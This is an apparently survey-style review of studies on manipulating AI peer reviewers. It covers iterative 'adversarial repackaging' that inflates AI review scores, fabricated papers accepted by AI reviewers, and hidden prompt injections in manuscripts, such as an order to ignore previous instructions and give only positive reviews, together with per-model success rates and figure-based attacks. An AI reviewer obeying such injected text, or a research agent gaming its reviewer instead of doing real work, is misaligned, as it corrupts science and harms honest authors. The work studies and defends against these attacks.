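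Li, Zhang and colleagues warn that inflated AI reviews could lead some editors to accept papers they would otherwise have rejected. This is plausible, but their experiments measured only AI reviewers' scores and included no editorial decisions, real or simulated.

### Adversarial repackaging

In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026) let the writer revise nearly the whole text, a method they call *adversarial repackaging*. They collected more than 500 unpublished preprints posted up to April 2026, which made it less likely that the papers were in the reviewers' training data. The writer could rewrite the abstract, introduction, related work, discussion and conclusion, and could rephrase the methods and analysis, but it could not change the data, tables, figures, equations or proofs.

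The loop ran for up to eight rounds. In each round, the writer (the same model as the reviewer) read three reviews, chose from more than 20 kinds of edit and revised the paper. A language-model judge then compared the new reviews with those of the original paper. The system kept a revision only if the praise had grown, the criticism had not become much harsher, and the revision scored higher than the best version so far on a combined measure of rating and comments.

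| Reviewer | Score before | Score after | Average gain | Papers that gained at least one point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.80 | 5.27 | 1.47 | 87.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.18 | 5.42 | 1.24 | 79.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 5.12 | 6.03 | 0.91 | 58.4% |
| Average | 4.37 | 5.57 | 1.21 | 75.1% |

A gain of one point is smaller than it sounds because the review form offered only the ratings 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10. A reviewer that moves up one option from "reject" adds two points, and if two of a paper's three reviewers do this, the paper's average rating rises by more than a point.

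Chance variation in the reviews explains little of the rise. Claude Sonnet 4's ratings of the same paper had a standard deviation of about 0.28 points. Picking the best of eight versions, each with three reviews, would inflate the score by about 0.2 points, and by less with the other two reviewers. Yang and colleagues also collected reviews of a subset of the revised papers from models not used in the search. Those papers gained 0.88 points on average from these models, compared with 1.42 from the model used in the search.

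On a subset of papers, the team compared its method with three simpler ones.

| Method | Gain with Claude Sonnet 4 | Gain with Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One full rewrite after one review (paper laundering) | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Repeated search over the abstract | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| Repeated full revision with a fixed set of edits | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Adversarial repackaging | 1.53 | 1.02 |

The abstract search was a reduced version of Kaneko's method, with 24 candidates per paper instead of 256, so its results probably understate that method's effect. They are still close to the 0.3 to 0.5 points estimated above for the other study of abstracts. The fixed-edit method used as many rounds and reviews as adversarial repackaging, but it didn't choose edits to suit the comments or use the judge's test to decide which revisions to keep. The comparison can't show which of these two differences mattered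 more.

### Praise is easier to win than criticism is to remove

The judge found stronger praise than in the original reviews in 86.1% of rounds and milder criticism in 68.4%. In the remaining 31.6%, the criticism became harsher, possibly because a paragraph explaining away a missing experiment also draws attention to its absence.

In 15.8% of the rounds that raised the score, the criticism also became harsher. The score apparently rose anyway because new praise outweighed the criticism. A builder who logs only the score would see progress in those rounds and miss the more serious problems described in the comments.

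Yang and colleagues also found that reframing a paper worked better than polishing it. Across all rounds, 30.8% produced a new best version. The figure was 49.3% for rounds that included a rewritten related-work section setting the paper apart from earlier research, and 44.9% for rounds that included an expanded discussion of the existing results. Rounds with better table formatting (29.8%), local polishing of the prose (27.8%) or algorithm boxes (26.5%) did slightly worse than average. This agrees with the finding that fancier vocabulary barely changes AI reviewers' scores.

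The writer chose its own edits and combined several in each round, so these percentages don't isolate the effect of any one edit. Reframing also didn't always have a higher success rate than polishing. The team classed removing self-deprecating words such as "modest" and "preliminary" as surface editing, yet rounds that included it succeeded 40.0% of the time, compared with 37.4% for rounds that reframed the abstract. This may be because AI reviewers tend to mark down cautious wording.

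### From 3 to 6 without a new experiment

One of the papers proposed a way to measure how well a method reduces complex data to a few dimensions, and tested the measure on two datasets with five methods. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the paper a 3 and listed six weaknesses. After the revisions, it gave the paper a 6, two options higher on the form, although the datasets, methods and numerical results had not changed.

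The reviewer had complained that two datasets were too few for a top venue. The writer described them as "complementary data regimes", and the new review repeated the phrase as a strength. It still called the experiments narrow but no longer said they fell short of a top venue. The reviewer had also said the theory was not rigorous enough, so the writer restated a known mathematical bound as a formal proposition. The new review credited the proposition and asked only for deeper analysis. It also echoed the revised text by calling the paper "the first" to address a fundamental gap, whereas the old review had said that it addressed "a genuine gap".

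Other complaints were about omissions. The reviewer had asked for a comparison with related measures, and this complaint softened after the writer added a paragraph on why one of them was impractical to compute. The reviewer had also asked how much computation the method needs, and that complaint disappeared after the writer added an analysis to the discussion. The writer also volunteered some limitations, which became the only two new weaknesses in the review. Of the six original weaknesses, three were gone and three were milder.

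Yang and colleagues argue that the reviewer mistook the appearance of addressing a problem for a solution. This seems right for the datasets and the proposition, but less convincing for the analysis of computation. If that analysis was correct, it answered the complaint, and a human reviewer should have dropped the point too. Their claim that the scientific content did not change at all is too strong for this paper.

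The same seems to be true of others. Three people compared 30 pairs of original and revised papers without knowing which was which, and judged the content preserved in only 20. They gave the experimental set-up 1.93 out of 2 for preservation but the main claims only 0.97, where 1 meant partially different or unclear. So an unknown part of the average gain of 1.21 points came from changing the papers' claims rather than presenting the same claims better.

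When a paper's weaknesses came from missing experiments, such as tests on more than one dataset or in realistic conditions, most of the improvement came in the first few rounds, and the score levelled off at around 5.0 to 5.5. On this form, a 5 is just below the acceptance threshold and a 6 is just above it. Rewriting alone could therefore bring such a paper to the borderline, but further rounds did little to lift it further.

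### When revision is meant to help

Builders of revision tools run a similar loop in good faith. *APRES* (2026) rewrites papers to raise their predicted impact and treats the higher predictions as evidence that AI feedback improved the papers. Adversarial repackaging also raises the score that guides the revision, so a higher score doesn't show whether the paper itself improved or only its presentation.

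A writer that can run experiments can get past the ceiling more honestly. *AppliedScientist* (Vats, Sharma et al., 2026) gave a research agent the code of 30 ICLR papers, 25 of them rejected, and let it add experiments over five rounds of review. The agent resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in execution, but only 2 of 18 in the underlying idea. Papers gained more when the agent responded to fresh reviews than when it received the same general instruction to review itself each time.

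An outside system, Stanford Reviewer, also gave the later versions higher scores, which makes it less likely that the agent had only learned to raise one reviewer's scores. But Vats and colleagues used Stanford Reviewer only on papers revised with reviewers' comments, so the claim that comments work better than self-review still rests on scores from the reviewer that wrote most of those comments.

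### Why other studies found smaller effects

Review Arcade suggests that repeated revision is much less effective. Hatzel and colleagues put their papers through ten rounds of review and editing, with Qwen 3.6 as the reviewer, and compared the first and last scores.

| What the writer could do | Score rose | Score fell |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the same paper reviewed again) | 27% | 28% |
| Superficial edits only | 36% | 22% |
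| Edits under a looser prompt | 31% | 25% |
| Anything, including invented evidence | 36% | 28% |

Superficial edits helped, especially with rejected papers. At the end, 36% of all papers and 42% of rejected ones scored higher. But 27% of papers scored higher with no edits, so most of the 36% may have risen by chance. The looser prompt had no significant effect. Permission to invent evidence helped less than the team expected. The writer mostly elaborated on the methods instead of making up results, and Hatzel and colleagues suggest that these additions may have contradicted the rest of the paper.

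Guiding rewrites with reviews didn't reliably raise scores in Li and colleagues' study of six rhetorical dimensions either. The guided rewrites scored 0.04 points lower than the unguided ones on average, and the difference ranged from −0.28 to +0.10 across combinations of writer, reviewer and prompt.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from how the studies handled bad revisions. Adversarial repackaging discarded about 70% of its rounds and went back to the best version. Review Arcade kept revisions that hurt the paper and built the next round on them. The rhetorical study allowed only one review and one further rewrite, with no selection between versions. The writer received the review as advice but got no feedback on whether following it had worked.

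The reviewers also differed in consistency. Yang and colleagues averaged three reviews from models that rated the same paper almost identically each time, whereas Review Arcade relied on Qwen 3.6, which is so inconsistent that a writer can't easily tell which edits helped. Keeping the best of the ten rounds would have made the Review Arcade figures look more impressive, but partly by chance. If 27% of unedited papers score higher on a single repeat, many more would do so at least once in ten repeats.

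The permitted edits also matter. The Review Arcade prompt with the clearest effect ruled out substantial changes, while adversarial repackaging could add discussion and reposition a paper against earlier work, two of its most successful edits. None of these studies changed only the selection step, so how much of the difference it explains is unknown. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because the fixed-edit method gained 0.55 to 0.90 points without using the judge to decide which revisions to keep.

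A research agent normally works under the conditions that produced the large gains. Its builder chooses the reviewer, can average as many reviews as the budget allows, and has no reason to keep a draft that scored worse than the previous one. The modest results of Review Arcade are somewhat reassuring for a conference whose authors revise blindly, but much less so for a builder whose agent uses its own reviewer to guide revisions.

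## Whether automated reviewers reject unsound papers

An automated reviewer can overrate a paper that reports real experiments with modest results, or accept a paper with invented results. The rewriting and revision studies mostly concern overrating. Accepting invented results is worse because other researchers may build on them, and because an agent that can earn the same score without running experiments has an incentive to skip them.

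### Papers with no experiments behind them

In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI reviewers accept unsound papers. They had GPT-5 write machine learning papers on 25 topics, with invented data and plots and no experiments. For each topic, it wrote four papers using each of five kinds of manipulation and four more combining all five, about 600 in total. They gave GPT-5 no information about the reviewers and no feedback from them.

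Three other OpenAI models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) each gave every paper an overall score, and the team averaged the three. To choose an acceptance threshold, the team had the same models review 200 real ICLR 2025 submissions. A threshold of 7 gave the acceptance rate closest to the conference's 31.7%. The team also used a lower threshold of 6.67, at which a passing paper had an estimated 50% chance of acceptance by people. If the reviewers give whole-number scores, one extra point from one reviewer raises a paper's average from 6.67 to 7.

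| Manipulation | Accepted at 7 | Accepted at 6.67 | Integrity concern from at least one reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggerated gains | 67.0% | 82.0% | 39.5% |
| Comparisons chosen to flatter the method | 32.0% | 49.0% | 35.2% |
| Impressive-looking statistics | 53.5% | 69.7% | 31.8% |
| Polished presentation | 44.0% | 59.0% | 30.6% |
| A proof with a hidden gap | 35.4% | 53.5% | 34.1% |
| All five combined | 52.0% | 69.0% | 51.7% |

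Roughly 32% of real submissions pass the threshold of 7. Every kind of fabricated paper passed at least that often, and papers with exaggerated gains passed about twice as often. Combining all five manipulations worked less well than exaggeration alone and drew more concerns, perhaps because there was more for the reviewers to detect.

All of these papers are fabricated, including those that were only polished, and the study includes no unmanipulated fabricated papers for comparison. The table therefore doesn't show how much each manipulation adds. The papers with flawed proofs differ from the others because a careful reader could find the error in the text. About a third of them still passed at the higher threshold.

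### Reviewers that raise doubts and accept anyway

Some reviews flagged the results as suspect but still gave an accepting score, which Jiang and colleagues call *concern-acceptance conflict*. They used GPT-5 to identify the reviews that raised integrity concerns, then calculated the share of those reviews that accepted the paper. Depending on the manipulation, this share was 26 to 52% for o3, 0 to 75% for GPT-4.1 and 50 to 100% for o4-mini.

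The most dramatic of these figures rest on very few reviews. The published percentages imply that o4-mini raised concerns about only some 27 of roughly 500 papers and accepted about 22 of those 27, while GPT-4.1 raised concerns about 22 papers and accepted half of them. The bigger failure for these two models was that they so rarely raised concerns. o3 raised concerns about some 180 papers and accepted about a third of them. If it accepted a much larger share of the papers it didn't flag, then its concerns did lower its scores, but not by enough.

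A human reviewer who suspected that a paper's results were invented would normally reject it for that reason alone. A language model writes its review and score as one stretch of text, and nothing forces the score to follow from the objections. Reviews of accepted papers also list weaknesses, so a remark about implausible results can become just another listed weakness, alongside a request for another ablation. This explanation is plausible, but BadScientist didn't test it.

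*Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) comes closer to testing this. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 22 submissions to ICLR 2027 and accepted 82% of them. Guo then removed the scores and recommendations from the reviews and asked the same model, in a fresh session, to rate each paper from its own critique. It accepted 36% of the papers this way, and 64% when it could also see the paper. Some of the difference is reasonable, since a critique may not convey everything good about a paper. But even with the paper in view, the model was more lenient when it wrote the review than when it read the review back, though the gap between 82% and 64% is only four papers.

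Newer models also lower their scores only slightly when a paper contains errors. In *PaperAnchor*, Nguyen and Bagci (2026) had Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 review 60 recent preprints in several versions, including one in which five numbers in the text contradicted the rest of the paper. More than nine in ten reviews of that version quoted at least one of the wrong numbers, while about one in ten reviews of the unaltered papers contained one of the same values by coincidence. Yet the average score fell by only 1.6 to 3.3 points out of 100.

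A small penalty is defensible here, because the changes were slight and a human reviewer might take them for typing errors. The penalties are much harder to defend when the team deleted the experiments section and every table. Opus's scores fell by 6.3 points, Sonnet's by 2.5 and Haiku's by 0.1. This may be partly because the scores barely change whatever a paper contains. In a pilot on a ten-point scale, the two smaller models gave most papers a 4, with or without the experiments.

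Nguyen and Bagci also planted errors in 24 drafts and had an agent revise them. About three errors per paper survived when nothing checked the numbers, and none survived with an automatic check. A fresh reviewer gave both sets of papers the same average score, 27.0, so removing the errors did not raise the agent's score. But agents that spent four rounds revising for a higher score, with real data available, did not make errors at a consistently higher rate than agents revising without that aim.

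### Asking for a fabrication check

Jiang and colleagues changed the review prompt to tell each model to look for fabrication, label the paper as supported or at risk of fabrication, and quote its evidence. The share of papers with at least one integrity warning rose from 57.3% to 86.0%, but acceptance also rose, from 28% to 44% at the threshold of 7 and from 37% to 58% at the lower threshold.

The reviewers accepted more papers with the check, but the figures don't show whether they accepted more fabricated ones. The figures combine 50 fabricated papers with 50 real ICLR submissions, and the team doesn't report acceptance separately for each group. All of the extra acceptances could be real papers, in which case the check improved the decisions.

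If 86 of the 100 papers drew a warning, at least 36 of the 50 real ones did, so the check raised many false alarms. If 58 papers passed at the lower threshold, at least eight of them were fabricated.

The labels, which the team does report by group, were not much use either. With the combined prompt, o3 flagged 82% of the fabricated papers as risky, but also 45% of the real ones. If one submission in ten were fabricated, about five in six of the papers o3 flagged would be real. The other two models flagged no fabricated papers. When the team asked for only the fabrication check, without a review, o3 flagged 98% of the fabricated papers and 84% of the real ones, while o4-mini flagged real papers more often than fabricated ones.

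### What a manuscript cannot reveal

*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) points out that BadScientist had no human reviewers, so the 82% is an outcome of AI review and not a conference acceptance rate. Human reviewers might not have done much better. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) cites an experiment at a machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that the organisers had inserted. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) likewise notes that experts sometimes miss major errors and recommend acceptance.

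The reviewers were also general-purpose models rather than models trained to judge soundness. They came from the same company as the writer, which may have made their reviews more favorable, and all three models are now old.

More fundamentally, the reviewers saw only the manuscript. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025), which describes another research agent, observes that a reviewer reading only the text could not tell if every ablation in a paper were invented. A competent fabricator makes the abstract, tables and plots agree with one another. Exaggerated gains may look implausible, but a reviewer that rejected every implausible result would also reject some of the best papers.

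Access to records of how the agent did the research seems to matter more than a better prompt. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* reports an audit by Luo and colleagues of AI-generated research in which half the cases had hidden methodological failures. The audit was right 53.7% of the time with the manuscript alone, barely better than guessing, and 81.5% of the time with the agent's records.

### Stricter is not the same as more perceptive

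No published study seems to have replicated BadScientist with reviewers from 2026. A replication would probably find much lower acceptance rates, mainly because newer models are stricter reviewers in general, which has little to do with fabrication. Guo ran twenty models on the same sample of ICLR 2027 submissions. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, accepted 82% of the papers, and Opus 5.5, released in September, accepted 12%. Human reviewers gave accepting scores in 31% of their reviews.

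So Opus 5.5 would presumably reject most of the fabricated papers, but it rejects most real papers too. Among papers that won awards at major conferences and that the models didn't recognize, Opus 5.5 gave rejecting scores to 7 of 12 and GPT-6.1 Sol to 16 of 20. A low acceptance rate for fabricated papers is evidence that a reviewer detects unsound work only if the same reviewer accepts sound papers noticeably more often. An acceptance threshold set for one version of a model also has to be reset for the next.

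### Planting known errors

Experimenters can test more directly whether a reviewer notices errors by inserting one into a real paper and checking whether the review mentions it. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) compared twelve reviewing systems this way in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*. They planted 357 errors in 30 preprints, half from astrophysics and half from machine learning. The errors ranged from a slightly misquoted value to percentages that add up to more than 100. Each model reviewed the papers once with a one-sentence request for a referee report and once with detailed instructions on what to check.

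| Reviewer | Astrophysics, short prompt | Astrophysics, detailed prompt | Machine learning, short prompt | Machine learning, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% | 63.9% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% | 43.9% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% | 11.1% | 51.1% |

With the short prompt, GPT-5.5 found about five times as many errors as Gemini 3.1 Pro, so AI reviewers can differ greatly in how thoroughly they check a paper. OpenReviewer-8B, a small model trained on about 79,000 conference reviews, found fewer than 2% of the errors in either field. Its size may explain this, but training a model to write reviews evidently doesn't guarantee that it will learn to find errors.

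False alarms were less of a problem than in BadScientist. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the objections to unaltered copies were judged clearly false, although objections to the mathematics were much less reliable.

Detailed instructions helped here, whereas the fabrication check in BadScientist mostly added noise. Both the models and the tasks differ. A planted error usually contradicts something else in the paper or in the literature, so a reviewer told where to look can find it. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, saw the same effect with two older open models. They found 12.1% of 145 planted errors when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2% when told to verify claims. Half of the reviews based on text alone also described figures the models had never received.

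Even the best systems miss many errors. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted errors in papers from eight fields. The best system, which uses GPT-5.5 to read a paper passage by passage, found 71.6% of them, while a single prompt to the same model found 59.8%. The best system caught 85% of the flaws in experimental design or analysis but only 47% of the small changes to equations. Six models combined found 83.3% of all the planted errors.

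In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, the worst 30, and all of them together 93. The seven that every system missed were all deletions, such as removing the authors' statement that they had reported every measure and exclusion. This gap is worrying for research agents because an agent that leaves out its failed runs leaves no wrong sentence for the reviewer to find. Neither of these two studies measured false alarms, so a reviewer that objected to everything could do well.

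Faulty reasoning may be even harder to detect. Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, altered papers so that their findings, results or conclusions no longer fit together. *ProReviewer* (2026) used 115 of these papers to compare reviewing systems. The AI Scientist-v2's reviewer, running on an open Qwen model, mentioned 21% of the errors, and the best system, ProReviewer itself, mentioned 27%. In some cases ProReviewer noted the error in its working log but left it out of the review. Errors that are mentioned in the review can also fail to affect the score.

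These detection rates overstate how well a reviewer protects against an agent that writes many drafts. Suppose a reviewer catches 70% of errors and rejects every paper in which it finds one, which is stricter than any of the models above. If an agent writes ten drafts with one serious error each, and the reviewer catches each error independently, at least one draft gets through with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. An agent that keeps its highest-scoring draft will then keep one whose error the reviewer missed.

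## Hidden instructions to AI reviewers

An author who wants a better AI review can also hide an instruction to the model in the manuscript, where human readers won't see it. This is an indirect *prompt injection*, in which an attacker puts text in a document that someone else will give to a language model, so that the model takes the text as an instruction. In a direct injection, the attacker types the instruction into the model's prompt. Zhu and colleagues point out that authors can't do this because the reviewer writes the prompt.

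### Why a model may obey the paper it is judging

An automated reviewer receives the request for a review, the conference's guidelines and the paper as one long text. If the paper contains the words "give a positive review only", a human reviewer would know that the author has no authority to order this, but a language model has to infer it because the request and the paper reach it as the same kind of tokens. A developer can label the paper as material to be judged, but the label is also text, and how reliably the model follows it depends on its training.

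The model can't ignore the paper, since the review has to depend on it. Papers can steer AI reviewers even when they contain no instructions. Ye, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We There Yet?*, found that AI reviews matched authors' admitted limitations 4.5 times as closely as human reviews did.

Hidden instructions are easier to police than presentation-only revision. Nobody can defend them as clearer writing, because people aren't meant to read them. Conferences forbid them but have no rule against a confident abstract. A program can also find evidence of them by comparing the text stored in the file with the text visible on the page. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in their survey of the field, *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, that a rewritten paper may contain no suspicious string.

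### The 2025 episode

In November 2024, a research scientist at Nvidia suggested on social media that authors getting harsh AI reviews could hide guidance for the model in their papers. The practice may have started with that post, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers*, which draws on reporting by *Nature*.

The following month, Ye and colleagues reported adding tiny white text to ICLR 2024 submissions that spelled out the strengths and minor weaknesses a favourable review would list. About 92% of these points then appeared in the AI reviews, compared with 3% without the text. The average rating, which a separate model derived from the reviews, rose from about 5.3 to 7.99. The average score from the first AI Scientist's reviewer also rose, from 3.40 to 6.27.

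Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (2025) made the practice news on 1 July 2025. Its reporters had found instructions hidden in white or extremely small type in 17 papers on the preprint server arXiv, mostly in computer science. The papers' lead authors worked at 14 institutions in eight countries.

Six days later, Zhicheng Lin, a psychologist at Yonsei University, ran his own search. In *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025), he counted 18 papers containing hidden instructions and sorted the instructions into four types.

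| Type of instruction | Papers | What it asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Positive review | 10 | Only praise, after an order to ignore all previous instructions |
| Acceptance | 3 | A recommendation to accept the paper for its "exceptional novelty" and other merits |
| Both | 2 | The two requests above, combined |
| Detailed outline | 3 | A review built from a list of major strengths and trivial weaknesses |

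The counts of 17 and 18 are compatible, since Lin searched later and with his own keywords. *Nature* also found 18, though not necessarily the same ones. *Nature*'s report of 44 institutions in 11 countries is not directly comparable with Nikkei's 14 in eight, because Nikkei counted only the lead authors' institutions, while *Nature*'s figure covers the papers' authors generally. A count can also depend on which version of a paper the searcher opens. The Star's *‘Give a positive review’* (2025) describes a paper from the National University of Singapore whose previous version contained the text but whose newest version did not. All these figures are probably minimums, because a keyword search finds only familiar wording. Lin found no cases on four other preprint servers or in published, peer-reviewed papers.

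The authors and their universities responded differently. An associate professor at KAIST in South Korea who had co-written one of the papers called the text inappropriate and said the paper would be withdrawn from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). KAIST said it had not known about the practice, did not tolerate it and would draw up guidelines on AI. The Singapore team's paper was also withdrawn from review. But a professor at Waseda University in Tokyo defended the text.

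ICML's organisers found hidden instructions in a handful of papers they had already accepted. With the conference about a week away, they left the papers in the programme and reported the authors to the conference's board. Nobody has shown that the hidden text helped any of these papers get accepted.

### The claim that it was a trap

The Waseda professor told Nikkei that the text was "a counter against 'lazy reviewers' who use AI". Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

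1. Many conferences forbid reviewers to have AI evaluate papers.
2. Some reviewers do it anyway.
3. Normally only an AI can read the hidden text, so it doesn't affect reviewers who follow the rules.
4. Text that affects only rule-breakers is a legitimate check on them.

The first step was true of ICML in 2025, though some publishers allowed AI in parts of the process. The second is clearly true. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICML rejected 497 papers in 2026 because reviewers linked to them had broken its rules on AI. The third step holds where the ban is total. But where reviewers may use AI to summarise a paper or check a proof, the hidden text could mislead a reviewer who is following the rules.

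The argument fails at the fourth step. A request for praise doesn't work as a trap because it doesn't reveal which reviewers used a model. If a reviewer pastes the paper into a model and gets back a favourable review, the author can't tell it from one written by a person. The reviewer suffers no penalty, the author benefits, and other authors competing for the same places lose out.

Lin points out that a genuine trap would use an instruction that does not benefit the author, such as an order to review a completely different paper. All 18 papers instead asked for a good review, although this kind of trap was available. In one set of tests that Wang and colleagues describe, hidden requests to cite a randomly chosen work succeeded in 98.6% of AI reviews on average, and conference organisers have used hidden marks to catch reviewers.

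Wanting to expose rule-breakers can't excuse the three detailed outlines, which told the model to include a few easily fixed weaknesses and so made the review look normal. It might excuse an order such as "do not highlight any negatives", because a review without a single criticism looks odd and a senior reviewer might investigate. But an author with that aim could also have told the organisers beforehand.

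ICML also rejected the defence. In ICML's *Publication Ethics*, the organisers compare the hidden text to a bribe, which is misconduct for the author to offer even though the reviewer isn't allowed to accept it. A researcher who was lead author on two affected preprints agreed in an online statement, *Official Statements on the Recent Incidents Involving My Preprints*, writing that the ban on AI reviews "does not in any way excuse my attempt at manipulation".

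Some people instead defend the practice as self-protection, which doesn't require the text to catch anyone. Timothée Poisot, a biologist at the University of Montreal, initially thought the idea was brilliant. He argued that reviewers who use AI aren't playing fair and that a negative AI review can damage a career. But his argument would justify at most an instruction not to review the paper, which would protect the author without giving them an advantage. Many AI reviewers have also tended to overrate papers, so authors as a group had less to fear from them than Poisot's argument suggests.

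### What the instructions did to scores

A high acceptance rate after an injection is hard to interpret without the rate before it. In *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, Keuper (2025) found that very simple injections could raise acceptance to 100%. But many of the models already had acceptance rates above 95% without an injection, so an injection could raise them very little.

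Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared scores with and without the hidden text in *Give a Positive Review Only*. They took one instruction of each type from the real papers in Lin's list, inserted it into 100 ICLR 2025 submissions, and had each AI reviewer score every version three times. Human reviewers had given the same papers an average score of 5.12.

| Hidden instruction | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-OSS-20B |
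|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.73 | 7.03 | 7.06 | 6.07 |
| Positive review | 5.78 | 6.92 | 7.73 | 8.45 |
| Acceptance | 6.55 | 7.07 | 7.99 | 6.96 |
| Both | 5.93 | 8.94 | 9.86 | 9.61 |
| Detailed outline | 6.97 | 7.71 | 8.45 | 9.05 |

The most common type of hidden instruction in the real papers was a plain request for a positive review, which had almost no effect on GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of the authors caught in 2025 would therefore have gained little if their reviewer used either model. But GPT-5 came out after the story broke, and many reviewers would have been using older, more vulnerable models.

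GPT-5 was less resistant to requests that didn't look like an attack. The detailed outline raised its average score by 1.24 points, from just below the usual acceptance level of 6 to well above it. The request for acceptance raised the average by 0.82 points on its own, but by only 0.20 when combined with the order to ignore previous instructions. Zhou and colleagues think that OpenAI trained GPT-5 to recognise this blatant order, and that this made the model less likely to follow the accompanying request. The pattern fits that explanation, but they didn't examine GPT-5's training.

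They also had a language model rewrite the instruction for up to three rounds, guided by the reviewer's response. The average score reached 9.84 with Gemini and 10.00 with DeepSeek, but only 6.99 with GPT-5. These figures use each paper's best score from any round, so luck probably accounts for some of GPT-5's rise. An author doesn't have to know which model will review the paper, because text optimised against GPT-5 also raised the other two models' scores by more than two points. Text optimised against DeepSeek, however, raised GPT-5's scores by just 0.15.

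The effect of hidden text also depends on what the user asks the AI reviewer to do. In a small test, Lin found that the hidden text changed nothing when he explicitly asked the model for criticism.

### Which reviewers resist

In the 12-model benchmark where they found AI reviewers overrating weak papers, Li and colleagues also hid an instruction in each paper to give only a positive review. They looked at papers that the same model had scored below 8 without the instruction.

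| Reviewer | Score rose | Score reached 8 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.8% | 67.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.7% | 67.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.9% | 56.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.5% | 1.8% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 was about as resistant as GPT-5.4. It gave higher scores to 9 to 13% of papers, depending on the conference. Some of these small increases may be due to chance variation between reviews. Newer models aren't always safer. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, released in May 2026, was as easy to sway as the older Gemini models.

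The figures for the Gemini models are less alarming than they look. Without the hidden instruction, Gemini 3 Flash gave only 13% of the ICLR 2025 papers a score below 8. The instruction raised scores for about three quarters of those, or roughly one in ten of all the ICLR 2025 papers. Most of the rest already had scores too high for an injection to matter much.

Li and colleagues also report that the resistant models softened their criticism. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, used fewer negative expressions for 39% of papers. That isn't clear evidence of an effect, because the number of negative expressions varies from one review to the next and may have risen for just as many papers.

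Zhao, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?*, found much less resistance. They tested 12 instructions and counted an attack as successful if the overall score rose by at least one point. Attacks succeeded 80% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5, 72% against GPT-4o and 68% against GPT-4.1. For most of the open models they tested, the success rate was between 64 and 76%. It was only 46% for one small model, largely because that model often failed to produce a usable review.

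Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the hidden instructions surprisingly often, given that the smaller Haiku 4.5 mostly did not. The two benchmarks used different instructions, and Li and colleagues tested all 12 models mainly on one blunt order, the easiest kind to recognise. Zhao and colleagues may also have made the attack easier. They describe the hidden text as part of the paper, but one of their formulas adds it to the reviewer's own prompt, where a model is more likely to follow it. If the experiments used that formula, the 80% figure is too high.

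Zhao and colleagues conclude that more capable models are easier to manipulate because they follow instructions better. That may be true among the models they tested, but GPT-5.4 is more capable than most of them and largely resisted manipulation. Training models specifically against injections probably matters more than capability.

On current evidence, the GPT-5 family and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly resist blunt instructions, though GPT-5 is vulnerable to subtler ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro resists the simplest requests but not the combined one. The Gemini Flash models, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and most small open models can be swayed. None of these benchmarks covers the models released in autumn 2026. *Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada et al., 2026), a study from the company behind The AI Scientist, still found AI review systems vulnerable to manipulation.

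A reviewer that ignores hidden instructions may still give a rewritten paper a higher score. With GPT-5-mini as the reviewer, the hidden instruction raised scores for only 10 to 20% of the low-scoring papers, while Yang and colleagues' adversarial repackaging raised scores by at least a point for 58% of papers. The two tests used different papers and scoring rules, but the gap is large. Training a model to refuse instructions in a manuscript does not protect against repackaging, which uses no instructions.

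### Attacks through figures

A reviewer that can process images can also be misled by them. Zhao and colleagues made changes too small for people to notice in a paper's figures, calculated to raise the reviewer's scores. With three small open models as reviewers, the total across eight ratings rose by 9 to 14 points, or an average of between one and two points per rating.

The attack needed full access to the model's internal workings, which authors don't have for commercial reviewers. Zhao and colleagues describe it as a stress test that gives an upper bound on how vulnerable a model is. The attack is more realistic against an open model, because anyone can download a copy and prepare figures against it. A search for suspicious sentences would miss the altered figure, because it contains no words addressed to the reviewer.

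### Finding and removing the text

The simplest defence is to ask the reviewer to look for hidden instructions before it scores the paper. When Zhou and colleagues tried this with DeepSeek, the reviewer detected 99 of 100 attacks, and the average score fell from 10.00 to 7.27, close to the 7.06 for clean papers. But large errors in both directions offset each other in that average, with 25 papers still scoring more than 1.5 points higher than they did without the hidden text and 17 scoring more than 1.5 points lower. The reviewer had apparently lowered some papers' scores because of the attack and followed the hidden instructions in others.

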